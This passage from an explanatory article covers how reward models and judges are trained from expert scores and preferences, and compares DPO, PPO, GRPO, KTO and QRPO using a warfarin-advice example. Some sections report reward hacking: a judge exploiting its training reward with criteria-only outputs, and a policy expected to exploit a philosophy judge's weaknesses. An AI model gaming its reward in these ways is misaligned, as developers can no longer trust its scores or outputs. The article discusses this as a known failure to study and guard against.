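The two experts' scores produce the same pairs, five wins and a tie. But if only the colleague scores A and only the physician scores B, the data contain a 5 for A and a 6 for B. A regression model would learn that B, the worse answer, is better, and so would a Bradley–Terry model if the developer made pairs by comparing scores across experts.

Centring the scores, by subtracting each expert's average, puts the colleague's A at +1.25 and the physician's B at +0.50, which is the right order. The colleague's centred scores are still exactly half the physician's, because she also uses a narrower range of the scale. Dividing each expert's centred scores by their standard deviation would make the two experts' scores identical.

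Centring works only if the experts have seen answers of similar quality. Suppose the colleague scores only A and B, and the physician only C and D. The colleague's average is 4.5, so A gets +0.5 and B gets −0.5. The physician's average is 4, so C gets +2 and D gets −2. C looks much better than A only because the physician also scored D, a dangerous answer. The averages become comparable when each expert scores hundreds of randomly assigned answers. A developer with little data does better to pair only answers that the same person scored.

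### Better, but good enough?

Centring also removes the overall level of the scores, so they no longer show whether an expert found the answers excellent or dreadful on the whole. Pairs lose this information too. If the policy had written only D and a new answer, E, which tells the woman to double the dose of ibuprofen, the physician would prefer D, and the data would record D only as the better of the two.

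The Bradley–Terry probability depends only on the difference between two rewards, so adding 10 to the reward of every answer to a prompt doesn't change the probabilities or the loss. Comparison data therefore can't determine how high a reward must be for an answer to be acceptable. This is a problem when a developer wants to discard bad answers from a training set, or wants a chatbot to stay silent when it has no good answer. Algorithms that only compare answers to the same prompt are unaffected, because the constant cancels.

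Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, repair the data by giving the expert an extra choice, to reject every answer on offer. They fix the reward of rejection at 0, which gives

P(expert chooses answer i) = e^r(i) / (1 + sum of e^r over all the answers)

An answer's reward is then the logarithm of the ratio of how often experts choose it to how often they reject all the answers. If 80% of physicians rejected both D and E, 15% chose D and 5% chose E, D's reward would be log(0.15 / 0.80) = −1.67 and E's would be −2.77. D's reward is still higher than E's, but both are below zero, so both answers are unacceptable.

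Rho and Lee tested a threshold learned from rejections on film reviews, using a program that generates several candidates and keeps the one with the highest reward. With an ordinary reward model, raising the number of candidates from 1 to 32 more than doubled how often the selected answer was unacceptable, because more candidates give the reward model more chances to overrate a bad one. The learned threshold reduced such cases by 70%. It is far easier to judge whether an answer has the right sentiment than whether medical advice is safe, so the size of the gain may not carry over to medicine.

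### Scores and preferences for the same answers

For years nobody could say which route was better, because the datasets differed in more than their format. For *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), Wang, Bukharin and colleagues at Nvidia collected both kinds of judgement on the same answers. Contract annotators read a prompt and two responses, rated each response on five qualities, including helpfulness from 0 to 4, and then said which they preferred and how strongly. They couldn't declare a tie, but they could mark both responses as invalid, and the researchers left those judgements out of the training data.

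Three to five people judged most pairs, and they often disagreed (weighted kappa for the raw preferences was 0.489). For each pair, the researchers kept the three most similar judgements, then dropped the 10% of pairs on which those three still differed widely. That raised kappa to 0.843. Removing a further 22%, whose average preference rounded to zero, raised it to 0.878 and left 7,118 pairs. Removing disagreement is bound to raise agreement, so the higher kappa measures how consistent the remaining data are and doesn't show that the dissenting annotators were wrong. The same filter applied to the three psychiatrists' judgements could have removed those of the psychiatrist with the unusual standard for disclaimers.

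The two kinds of judgement largely matched. The difference between two helpfulness scores correlated at 0.90 with the strength of preference. But when both responses had the same helpfulness score, annotators still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases. Likewise, the physician who gave B and C a 6 each might, if forced to choose, decide that a missing reason is worse than a missing painkiller, or the reverse, but we couldn't tell which from the scores. Wang and colleagues also tried making pairs out of the scores, as in the warfarin example, and found that these trained comparatively poor Bradley–Terry models, though they give no figures for this early experiment. They suspect that people who rate responses one at a time overlook differences they would notice in a direct comparison.

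They then trained reward models from the same 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response. The score reflects how often the reward model gives the better response the higher reward.

| Training | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, plain | 91.5 |
| Bradley–Terry, margin | 91.5 |
| Bradley–Terry, scaled | 92.7 |
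| Regression on all five qualities | 92.4 |
| Regression on helpfulness only | 93.0 |
| Regression on helpfulness, then scaled Bradley–Terry | 93.7 |
| The same, with the weights pushed further in the same direction | 94.1 |

With about 3,000 test items, chance can move a score by roughly half a point, so the 0.3-point difference between regression and the scaled loss means little, and Wang and colleagues treat the two as equal. The plain version is further behind, which fits the idea that ignoring the size of a preference makes the model worse. The combination scored highest, and in October 2024 it led a public ranking of more than 140 reward models. This may be because the ratings show how good an answer is, while the comparisons show small differences between answers.

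The combined model's rewards are harder to interpret, though. The regression model's outputs mostly stayed between 0 and 4, where 4 means perfectly helpful. The combined model's outputs on RewardBench ranged from −33.5 to 2.7, and a reward of −5 is meaningful only when compared with the rewards of other answers to the same prompt.

The test was also biased. On its hardest category, the combined model scored 85.7, well behind a rival's 91.4. Wang and colleagues split the category by whether people or GPT-4 had chosen the better response. The two models were within 2.2 points where people had chosen, but the rival led by between 10.8 and 19.2 points where GPT-4 had. The rival's training data included GPT-4's judgements, so it may have been better at predicting GPT-4's choices but no better at predicting people's.

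### Judges trained to give a score

A judge is an ordinary language model that scores answers. It can take a scoring guide as input along with the answer and write out its reasoning before giving a score, whereas a reward model that outputs only a number gives no reasons and has no place for instructions that change from task to task. Developers can use a judge without further training or train it on expert scores.

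Şahinuç, Dutta and Gurevych (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Scientific Writing Evaluation*, trained a 7-billion-parameter judge on graded peer reviews and literature summaries. They wanted it to assess a single text, which models trained on pairs of texts can't do properly. The judge read the criteria, reasoned, and gave a score. It was trained by reinforcement learning, so nobody had to write example reasoning for it to copy. The reward was 1.5 for the correct score, 0.5 for any other score on the scale, and less for a score off the scale or no score. In a second round, the judge reconsidered its own reasoning. The reward was highest for correcting a mistake, and the penalty was largest for changing a correct score to a wrong one.

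The resulting judges were more accurate than the comparison models on every aspect of the peer reviews, and also did better on kinds of scientific text they weren't trained on. Oddly for a five-point scale, the reward ignores how far a wrong score is from the correct one. If the correct score is 5, a judge earns 0.5 for answering either 4 or 1. Training also pushed the judges toward exploiting the reward with outputs that dealt only with the scoring criteria, and the researchers had to add a penalty for answers of unsuitable length.

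Training a judge on the verdict alone leaves its reasoning unchecked. The danger is greatest when there are only two possible verdicts, because a random guess is right half the time. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined judges that compare two responses and explain their choice. Among strong models, about 20–30% of the correct choices came with a flawed explanation, and for one smaller judge the figure was 44%. The mismatch was rare in mathematics, where bad reasoning seldom leads to the right number. The study counted an explanation as flawed if it differed too much from one a human had written, so some of these judges may have had good reasons that the human didn't mention. Even so, a judge that correctly marks answer D down, but does so for its abrupt tone, will fail on a politely worded D.

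### A judge of philosophical arguments

A third design uses the language model's ordinary output to give a score, without written reasoning. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* applies this design to LMCA, the dataset of expert-rated critiques. LMCA has many scores but few written comments, so a judge had little expert reasoning to imitate.

The researchers prompt the model for one digit from 0 to 9. The model assigns a probability to each digit before it writes one, and the researchers take the average of the digits weighted by those probabilities. If the model puts half its probability on 7 and half on 8, the score is 7.5. The method needs no sampling, so the same critique always gets the same score. The untrained model, Qwen 3.6-27B, had an error of 0.108 with this method, slightly worse than the 0.100 it had when it reasoned at length first.

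That error comes from a measure that Cooper and colleagues devised for the dataset. For each position, it compares the judge's ordering of every pair of critiques with the expert's. A pair in the right order adds 0, and a pair in the wrong order adds the difference between the expert's two scores. The total is divided by the number of pairs, then averaged over all positions. On the warfarin answers, with scores rescaled to 0.8, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.2, a judge that only swapped A and B would have an error of 0.2 / 6 = 0.03. A judge that put D first and got the rest right would have an error of (0.6 + 0.4 + 0.4) / 6 = 0.23. Swapping two critiques with close scores therefore adds little to the error, and scoring every critique uniformly too low adds nothing.

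The researchers trained the judge to match a bell curve (Gaussian) centred on the expert's score. If they had penalised only the distance between the judge's average digit and that score, the judge could have matched a middling score by putting half its probability on 0 and half on 9, even though neither is close to it. If the score falls on 6 and the curve has a standard deviation of one digit, chosen here for illustration, the target puts about 40% on 6, 24% each on 5 and 7, and 5% each on 4 and 8. An answer of 7 therefore counts as much closer to correct than an answer of 1. The curve also allows for the expert's own uncertainty.

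The team split the data into training and test portions in five ways and trained a small set of added weights on each split. The judge improved on all five, closing about half the gap to Anthropic's much stronger Claude Opus 4.8. On one split, the error fell from 0.111 to 0.076 after three passes through the training data. Twelve passes lowered it to 0.053 using only 262 critiques, so three passes had been too few. The longer run covered only that split, so the 0.053 figure is less certain than the improvement across all five.

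Most of the gain came from more accurate scoring of bad critiques. One test portion included 58 model-written critiques that the expert rated at 0.1 or below. Before training, the judge gave them an average score of 0.72 and rated 29% of them at 0.9 or more. It rated 10% that high among 42 human-written critiques that the expert had scored equally low. After training, it rated none that high in either group. The untrained judge may have mistaken fluent, confident prose for good argument, but its initial scores were probably also inflated because the test used critiques that judges tend to overrate.

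The team had the critiques reworded to check whether the judge had only learned to distrust a certain style, and the gain remained. It also mostly remained after translation into Mandarin, where two of the five splits got worse after three passes but the longer training cut the error from 0.098 to 0.055. So the judge hadn't simply memorised wording, though it could still rely on other features that a paraphrase preserves, such as the kind of objection a critique raises. For the most part, a low error also means only that the judge agrees closely with Emery Cooper, who rated nearly all the critiques.

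Nobody had yet trained a policy against this judge. The team names that as the next step and expects reward hacking, in which a policy learns to exploit the judge's weaknesses instead of reasoning better. The 58 worthless critiques were an easier test for the judge than such a policy would be, because no model had been trained to get them past it.

### What test scores predict

Developers can use tests such as RewardBench to judge a reward model before committing weeks of computing to it, but the scores have been poor predictors of training results. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models, a higher RewardBench score went with a worse policy after training.

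Newer tests are harder and broader. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) gives the reward model four answers instead of two. In most categories only one is correct, so guessing scores 25% instead of 50%. About 70% of the 1,865 prompts are unpublished questions from real users. Leading models scored 20 or more points lower than on the original test. The best model scored 84.1 overall but 66.3 on checking whether answers follow precise instructions, such as avoiding a given letter. In one category, prompts have several right answers, such as a request to name a colour of the rainbow. The reward model should score right answers above wrong ones by a wider margin than the gap between its scores for "red" and "green", or the policy will learn an arbitrary preference for one of those colours.

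*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, lists further tests of reward models for long documents, where an error may be anywhere in the text, and for personal preferences between answers of similar overall quality. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), the test of personal preferences, reports that its scores correlate considerably more closely with the quality of the resulting policy than those of other benchmarks do.

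Malik and colleagues checked their test in two ways. First, they had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 candidate answers, and the quality of the picks correlated at 0.87 with the test score. Then they trained policies with 17 reward models. The weakest reward models produced worse policies, but those with test scores anywhere between 49.8 and 68.5 produced about equally good ones. Some of the highest scorers hardly helped. These had been built from a different language model than the policy, or trained on a different kind of prompt. The researchers advise developers to copy the recipe of a high-scoring reward model, starting from their own policy's model, rather than download the reward model itself.

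*R-Align* (2026) gives a starker example, with two judges that had similar scores on three current tests. The reward rose steadily during training with both judges, but one policy kept improving on general, scientific, coding and instruction-following tasks while the other collapsed. Even with the same reward model, results can depend on the training algorithm. The 94.1 model from *HelpSteer2-Preference* raised a policy's score on a set of hard user requests from 55.7 to 85.0 with one algorithm, but only to 58.6 with another.

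### What makes a good teacher

Picking the best of 16 answers requires only a correct ranking, but training a policy also depends on how far apart the rewards are. In the warfarin example, a reward model might give A, B, C and D rewards of 5.6, 5.5, 5.5 and 5.4. The ranking is perfect, but the gaps are so small that training would barely favour A over D. Rescaling all the rewards may not help, because the model's wide gaps may be between sensible answers and gibberish that the policy never writes.

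Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, turned this into mathematics. They measure spread by the reward variance, the average squared distance between an answer's reward and the policy's average reward on that prompt, with each answer counted as often as the policy writes it. They prove that the time needed to raise the reward by a fixed amount has a minimum, which grows as the variance shrinks:

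minimum time ∝ 1 / (variance)^(1/3)

If the four answers are equally likely, the physician's scores have a variance of 4.75. The flattened rewards have a variance of 0.005, 950 times smaller, so the minimum training time is about ten times as long. This minimum applies to improving the answers' true quality as well as their reward. Training can therefore be arbitrarily slow with a perfectly accurate reward model, and fast with one that ranks nearly every pair wrongly but gives a high reward to a single good answer. Since the variance depends on what the policy writes, the best reward model for one policy may be nearly useless for another.

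They tested this by training a 2.8-billion-parameter policy with several reward models. A separate, stronger reward model stood in for human judgement and defined the true quality of answers. Five reward models differed in how many of their training pairs were on-policy, meaning written by the policy itself. For a sixth, they kept the true ranking of answers but deliberately shrank the differences between rewards.

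| Reward used in training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's own answers | Accuracy on other models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on on-policy pairs only | 0.630 | 0.660 | 0.630 |
| Half on-policy pairs | 0.555 | 0.640 | 0.758 |
| No on-policy pairs | 0.314 | 0.587 | 0.762 |
| True order, flattened | 0.111 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| True quality itself | 0.256 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The policy improved more slowly when trained with the flattened reward model than with less accurate ones. For the first couple of passes through the data, even using the true quality as the reward worked less well than using one of the imperfect models. After one pass, the gain in true quality correlated at 0.83 with the variance of the reward, at −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers, and at 0.94 with a combination of variance and accuracy.

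The negative figure is not a good reason to prefer inaccurate reward models, because it comes from a handful of cases, including one that the researchers built to be accurate and slow. They also note that the relationship can differ with other reward models. Accuracy matters more the longer training lasts, because an inaccurate reward eventually pushes the policy in the wrong direction. In a second experiment, with publicly available reward models, training on the one with the largest variance increased that model's own reward the most, but the answers did not improve because the model was inaccurate.

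The table's two accuracy columns show that the reward model trained without on-policy pairs was right 76% of the time on other models' answers, which is what a published test would measure, but only 59% of the time on the answers it would have to grade. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026), from the same Princeton group, examines which reward errors harm training. A wrong reward for an answer that the policy almost never writes has almost no effect. The same is true of ranking two poor answers in the wrong order, as long as both get less than the average reward. Some errors help. In one simulation, the best answer was worth 1, a mediocre but much more common answer 0.8, and every other answer −1. With correct rewards, the policy moved toward the mediocre answer and stayed there for a long time. When the researchers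 wrongly gave the mediocre answer −1, the policy moved directly to the best one. A policy that mostly writes answers like B could get stuck in the same way, scoring 6 and seldom trying answers like A.

Shang and colleagues used this to define a revised accuracy score that doesn't count the harmless errors, and tried to predict how well 13 reward models would train each of four policies. The revised score usually did better than plain accuracy, but its correlation with the actual gains stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. For now, to find out whether a reward model will improve a particular policy, developers have to run some of the training and have experts review the resulting answers.

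## Refining the model's answers with the reward

Once a developer has the physician's scores, or a reward model that predicts them, the weights can start to change. If training aimed only for the highest average reward, the policy would end up writing answer A word for word every time, or whatever other text the reward model happened to overrate. Most methods therefore aim for a high reward minus a charge for moving away from the starting model:

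objective = average reward − β × KL divergence from the starting model

The KL divergence is the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's new probability and its starting probability, averaged over the answers that the new policy writes. It is 0 if the probabilities haven't changed. The developer chooses β, the penalty for each unit of divergence. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy close to the kind of answers on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy collapsing into a single high-reward answer. The penalty doesn't fully prevent over-optimisation.

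### The best trade-off

Suppose the starting model writes each of the four warfarin answers with probability 0.25, the physician's scores are the rewards, and β is 2.

| Policy | A | B | C | D | Average reward | KL divergence | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 5.50 | 0 | 5.50 |
| Always A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8.00 | 1.39 | 5.23 |
| Best trade-off | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 7.01 | 0.31 | 6.39 |

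At this price, always writing A is worse than not training at all. The last row comes from an exact formula:

new probability = starting probability × e^(reward / β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. With β at 2, the formula multiplies A's probability by e^4 = 54.6, B's and C's by e^3 = 20.1, and D's by e^1 = 2.7, then divides each result by Z. Lowering β to 1 weakens the penalty on divergence, and the probabilities become about 0.79, 0.11, 0.11 and 0.002.

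The best policy depends on the starting probabilities as well as the rewards. If the model had begun by writing D 97% of the time and each of the other answers 1% of the time, the best policy at β = 2 would still write D 74% of the time. If an answer's starting probability is zero, it stays zero whatever the reward.

Adding a constant to all the rewards doesn't change the probabilities, because Z absorbs it, so a reward model trained on preference pairs can be used here. The spread of the rewards does matter, though. The stricter colleague from the last section scored the answers 5, 4, 4 and 2, and with her scores the same β gives A a probability of only 0.41 and D 0.09. A developer who switches experts without rescaling their scores in effect changes β.

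Large changes in the policy bring diminishing returns. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) reports that in Anthropic's early experiments the reward rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, so doubling the gain in reward took about four times the divergence.

The best policy has a formula, but developers still have to train the model because the formula includes Z, a sum over every answer the model could write. Z equals the average of e^(reward / β) over the starting model's answers, so a developer could try to estimate it from a sample. But rare answers with very high rewards dominate that average. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, calculate that with β at 0.1 and rewards that follow a standard bell curve, a usable estimate would take about 10^40 samples. Practical methods have to get near the best policy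 without estimating Z this way.

### Picking, copying and weighting

Best-of-n sampling draws n answers from the model, scores them with the reward model, and shows the user the one with the highest reward. It doesn't change the model's weights. With four draws from the starting model, the woman sees A if at least one draw is A, which has a probability of 1 − 0.75^4 = 0.68. She sees D only if all four draws are D, which has a probability of 0.004. These probabilities fall between those of the exact solutions for β = 2 and β = 1. But for as long as the model is in use, it has to write four answers to every question, and the reward model has to score them. Raising n can also backfire, as it did on Rho and Lee's film reviews.

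The developer can make the improvement permanent by training the model to imitate the selected answers. The loss for each answer is the negative logarithm of its probability, as in ordinary imitation, but here the model wrote the answers itself. This method doesn't need a reward model, because the physician's scores are enough to select A. However, the training doesn't use her assessments of B, C and D. D becomes less likely only because A becomes more likely, and harmless answers that nobody selected become less likely for the same reason.

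That loss of information can hurt the model's performance. Matrenok and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on programming problems, using the share of tests passed as the reward. The model's average pass rate was 20.9% before training. Fine-tuning on correct solutions alone lowered this to 18.8%, whereas direct preference optimisation, which also used the worse solutions, raised it to 30.2%.

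A developer can keep all four answers by weighting them:

loss = −(sum of weight × log of the answer's probability)

If each weight is e^(score / β) divided by the sum of these values over the prompt's answers, the weights at β = 2 are 0.56, 0.21, 0.21 and 0.03. With enough answers from the starting model, the policy with the lowest loss is the exact solution. With only four answers per prompt, that policy is a rough approximation, and the model still imitates D a little. At a very small β, nearly all the weight falls on A, so training is almost the same as imitating only the best answer.

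### DPO: training on pairs without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, gets rid of Z by comparing two answers. Rearranging the exact formula gives each reward in terms of probabilities:

reward = β × log(new probability / starting probability) + β × log Z

Z is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it disappears when we subtract one reward from another:

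reward(A) − reward(D) = β × [log ratio(A) − log ratio(D)]

Here the log ratio is the logarithm of an answer's new probability divided by its starting probability. In the β = 2 solution, A rises from 0.25 to 0.56, a log ratio of 0.81, and D falls from 0.25 to 0.028, a log ratio of −2.19. The difference between the log ratios is 3, and multiplying it by β gives 6, which is the difference between the physician's scores of 8 for A and 2 for D.

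The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards, so Rafailov and colleagues put this expression into its loss:

DPO loss = −log(1 / (1 + e^−gap)), where gap = β × [log ratio(winner) − log ratio(loser)]

This is the loss for training a reward model on pairs of answers, with the policy's own log ratios in place of the rewards. Lowering it trains the policy directly. The program calculates how likely each answer is under the starting model and the current one, then adjusts the current model's weights to make the winner more likely and the loser less likely.

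The size of the adjustment depends on how badly the current policy orders the pair. The adjustment has a weight of 0.5 at the start, when the gap is 0. The weight falls to 0.05 if the gap reaches 3 in the right direction and rises to 0.95 if it reaches 3 in the wrong direction. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting. With it, DPO did at least as well as the standard reinforcement-learning method at sentiment control, summarisation and dialogue, on models of up to 6 billion parameters.

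Because pairs don't record how strongly a physician prefers one answer, DPO keeps pushing B's probability toward zero even if every physician prefers A to B only slightly. A variant, IPO, replaces the loss with the squared distance between the difference in log ratios and a fixed target of 1 / (2β), so training stops increasing the difference once it reaches the target.

A second weakness comes from the subtraction that removed Z. Suppose training lowered A from 0.25 to 0.20 and D from 0.25 to 0.01. The log ratios again differ by 3, so the loss on this pair is the same as for the ideal policy, but the model now gives its best answer less often. The lost probability has gone to other answers, possibly ones that no expert has read. Matrenok and colleagues cite earlier studies in which DPO-like training often lowered both probabilities, and argue that this makes long training runs unstable.

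### Using scores or labels one at a time

Matrenok and colleagues' own method, QRPO, keeps the scores and makes Z easy to calculate. It replaces each reward with a quantile, the share of the starting model's answers to that prompt that score no higher. Quantiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1 however the original scores were distributed, so Z is always β × (e^(1/β) − 1). Every answer then has its own target, with no partner needed:

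target log ratio = quantile / β − log Z

At β = 0.1, an answer that beats 99% of the starting model's answers should become about nine times as likely. One that beats 75% should fall to 0.82 times its starting probability, and one that beats 25% should become about 180 times less likely. On the programming problems, QRPO reached 32.7%, a little ahead of DPO. QRPO is harder to use with expert scores because the quantiles require many scored answers to each prompt, and a physician can't score them as quickly as a reward model can.

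Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), named after two psychologists who studied how people weigh gains and losses, needs only a label of good or bad. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, set out its loss, which, with good and bad answers weighted equally, comes to:

s = β × (log ratio − average KL divergence)

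loss for a good answer = 1 / (1 + e^s)

loss for a bad answer = 1 / (1 + e^−s)

At the start of training, every answer has a loss of 0.5. Suppose β is 1, training has doubled A's probability and divided D's by ten, and the average KL divergence across prompts is 0.1. A's loss is then 0.36 and D's is 0.08. The loss function subtracts the average divergence from each answer's gain in log probability, so a good answer's loss falls below 0.5 only when its gain is larger than that divergence.

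To label answers good or bad from their scores, a developer has to choose a threshold. A threshold of 6 labels A, B and C good and D bad, so the model no longer learns that A is better than B. A threshold of 7 gives B and C the same bad label as D. The stricter colleague gave A, her favourite answer, a 5, so either threshold would label it bad unless the developer first adjusted for her strictness.

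KTO suits datasets in which most prompts have only one scored answer, because it doesn't need a second answer for comparison. Its loss also can't exceed 1, which limits the damage from a mislabelled answer, whereas the DPO loss on a mislabelled pair has no upper limit.

### PPO and GRPO: scoring new answers throughout

The physician can grade a set of answers once, and a developer can train on them with any of the methods above except best-of-n. Policy-gradient methods need new scores throughout training, because the policy keeps generating new answers. The program draws an answer from the current policy, obtains its reward, and raises or lowers the answer's probability in proportion to its advantage, which is the reward minus the expected reward. Subtracting the expected reward makes training much less erratic. Without the subtraction, drawing D would make D more likely, because its score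 of 2 is positive.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm behind InstructGPT, trains another model, the value model, to predict the reward to expect. If it predicts 5.5 for the warfarin question, A has an advantage of 2.5 and D of −3.5. For each token, PPO then tries to increase the smaller of two products:

ratio × advantage

clipped ratio × advantage

The ratio is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the answer. Clipping keeps the ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε at 0.2, making a token of A more likely brings no further benefit once it is 1.2 times as likely as it was, and making a token of D less likely brings none once it is 0.8 times as likely. The program can therefore update the policy several times from one batch of answers without letting a few scores change it too much.

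PPO usually subtracts the KL penalty directly from the reward. If A has become twice as likely as it was under the starting model, its reward at β = 2 falls from 8 to 8 − 2 × 0.69 = 6.6. PPO requires running the policy, the starting model, the reward model and the value model, which makes it computationally demanding and awkward to set up.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek used for R1, drops the value model. The policy writes a group of answers to one prompt, and the group's own average takes the place of the prediction:

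advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

The physician's scores have an average of 5.5 and a standard deviation of 2.18.

| Generated answer | Reward | Reward minus average | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | +2.5 | +1.15 |
| B | 6 | +0.5 | +0.23 |
| C | 6 | +0.5 | +0.23 |
| D | 2 | −3.5 | −1.61 |

B has a positive advantage even though it offers the woman nothing for her pain, because D's low score lowers the average. Once the policy stops writing D, a group might score 8, 6, 6 and 8, which gives B an advantage of −1. Training therefore makes B more likely at first and less likely later, although its score is the same.

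Dividing by the standard deviation puts every prompt on the same scale. A reward model that gave the four answers 5.6, 5.5, 5.5 and 5.4 would produce advantages of 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, as large as those from the physician's scores. That helps if the small gaps are real, but if they are noise, the policy learns from them just as strongly. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) leaves the division out. It also drops the original formula's division of each answer's contribution by its length, because earlier work had found that this biases training. Dividing by length gives a long bad answer a smaller penalty per token than a short one.

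GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every answer has the same reward. DPO has the same blind spot, since equal scores make no pairs. The likeness goes further, as *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) shows for rewards that are simply right or wrong. Without clipping, GRPO's update is an average of "raise this good answer, lower that bad one" over all the good–bad pairs in the group, and DPO's update has the same form with different weights. GRPO multiplies the average by

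√(number good × number bad) / group size

In a group of four, this is 0.50 for two good answers and two bad, 0.43 for a three-to-one split, and 0 when all four are alike. The policy therefore learns the most from prompts it answers well about half the time.

### Which methods are reinforcement learning?

Rafailov and colleagues call DPO "RL-free" because it has no separate reward model and no sampling during training. Matrenok and colleagues object that DPO has the same objective as PPO, reward minus a penalty for divergence, which comes from reinforcement learning. They prefer to distinguish methods that improve a policy using its own new answers, such as PPO and GRPO, from methods that use whatever data are available to fit the policy to the objective's exact solution, such as DPO and QRPO.

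Under the definition in the first section, the loss matters less than whether the policy writes new answers during training.

| Method | Learns from | Is a fixed set of expert scores enough? | Reinforcement learning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | Nothing, as the weights stay the same | No | No |
| Fine-tuning on the best answers | The top answer to each prompt | Yes | Only if repeated on new answers |
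| Score weighting | All answers, in proportion to their weights | Yes | Only if repeated on new answers |
| DPO | Preference pairs | Yes | Only if the pairs keep coming from the current policy |
| QRPO | Scores and their rank among the starting model's answers | Yes, with many scores per prompt | Only if repeated on new answers |
| KTO | Good or bad labels | Yes | Only if repeated on new answers |
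| PPO, GRPO | Rewards for new answers | No | Yes |

For rows with "No" and "Yes" in the last two columns, training requires scoring tens of thousands of answers as it runs. A reward model usually does this, though a judge or an automatic check can do it instead.

### Old answers against new ones

Lanchantin and colleagues at Meta tested how much it helps to generate new answers during training. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 questions that people had asked ChatGPT. A reward model scored the generated answers, and for DPO the team paired the best answer to each question with the worst. In the offline version, the starting model generated all the answers before training began. In the other versions, the team replaced the model generating the answers with an updated copy of the policy every ten updates, every five, or every one. The table shows results on two sets of user requests,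 each graded by two versions of GPT-4.

| Training | AlpacaEval, GPT-4 | AlpacaEval, GPT-4o | Arena-Hard, GPT-4 | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.3 | 21.3 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| DPO, offline | 53.2 | 38.3 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| DPO, new writer every 10 updates | 81.6 | 59.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| DPO, new writer every 5 updates | 78.7 | 60.7 | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| DPO, new writer every update | 83.1 | 60.1 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
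| GRPO | 75.2 | 55.0 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

Offline DPO scores lowest among the trained models in every column. The other four are much closer together, and which one leads depends on the test and the judge. Results were similar on a set of 500 mathematics problems. The model started at 47.4% and reached 53.7% with offline DPO, while the versions trained on newer answers, including GRPO, reached between 57.2% and 58.9%. Replacing the model that writes the answers only once every 100 updates was enough to reach that range.

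Training once on a physician's scores of the starting model's answers is comparable to offline DPO. The larger gains depend on scoring new answers that the physician hasn't read. In this experiment, the same reward model scored both the old and new answers. A developer working with human experts would instead have to score the new answers with a prediction of the experts' judgement, and some of the gain could disappear if that prediction is poor.

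In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) did about 240 training runs on models of four sizes, using school mathematics problems with a known answer. At 1.5 billion parameters, a form of GRPO scored 58.0%, imitation of correct solutions 54.4%, KTO 51.2% and offline DPO 49.1%. GRPO was learning from new answers and DPO from old ones, so the GRPO result need not contradict the theory that the two methods are equivalent, though Li thinks it partly does. None of the 20 DPO variants tested at that size was significantly better than plain DPO.

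In Li's main result, the ranking of the methods reversed with model size. SimPO, a DPO variant that leaves out the starting model and averages over an answer's length, came last at 1.5 billion parameters with 38.7%. At 7 billion it came first with 85.8%, while imitation fell to last with 76.4%. However, the marking was strict about format. Under looser marking, SimPO's score drops by 4.9 points and imitation's rises by 3.9, which shrinks the gap between them from 9.4 points to less than 1. Much of the reversal therefore reflected how the models laid out their answers. Li also had no GRPO results above 1.5 billion parameters. On harder mathematics, five methods that had been 19.3 points apart came within 0.54 points of each other.

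Karouzos and colleagues tested whether training on human preferences carries over to a new subject. They trained models to summarise Reddit posts, then had them summarise news articles, with a judge comparing each summary to a human-written one. Llama-3.1-8B trained with DPO won 85% of the comparisons on Reddit but only 38% on news. With GRPO, it won 63% on Reddit and 59% on news. But for another model of similar size, the win rate fell by only 1 point from Reddit to news with DPO and by 8 points with GRPO. The training data often mattered more than the method. Models usually transferred best when trained on examples in the new subject written by a larger model, though this also made their summaries much more alike.

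The choice of prompts matters too. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, used a reward model to grade the policy's new answers on tasks that no program can check. With one set of varied prompts, the reward model had difficulty scoring the answers reliably. The reward rose slowly, and the policy got worse at scientific reasoning and at following instructions. The team switched to the prompts from an older human preference dataset, without using the preferences. It also reduced the reward for overlong answers to guard against a fault that did serious damage in the next experiment.

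### PrefBERT: a small model trained on ratings

*Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes training a reward model on rated answers and then using it to train a policy. The reward model, PrefBERT, has only 150 million parameters. Each of its 19,000 training examples consists of a reference answer, a generated answer and a rating from 1 to 5. The team rescaled the ratings to the range 0 to 1 and trained PrefBERT to predict them by regression.

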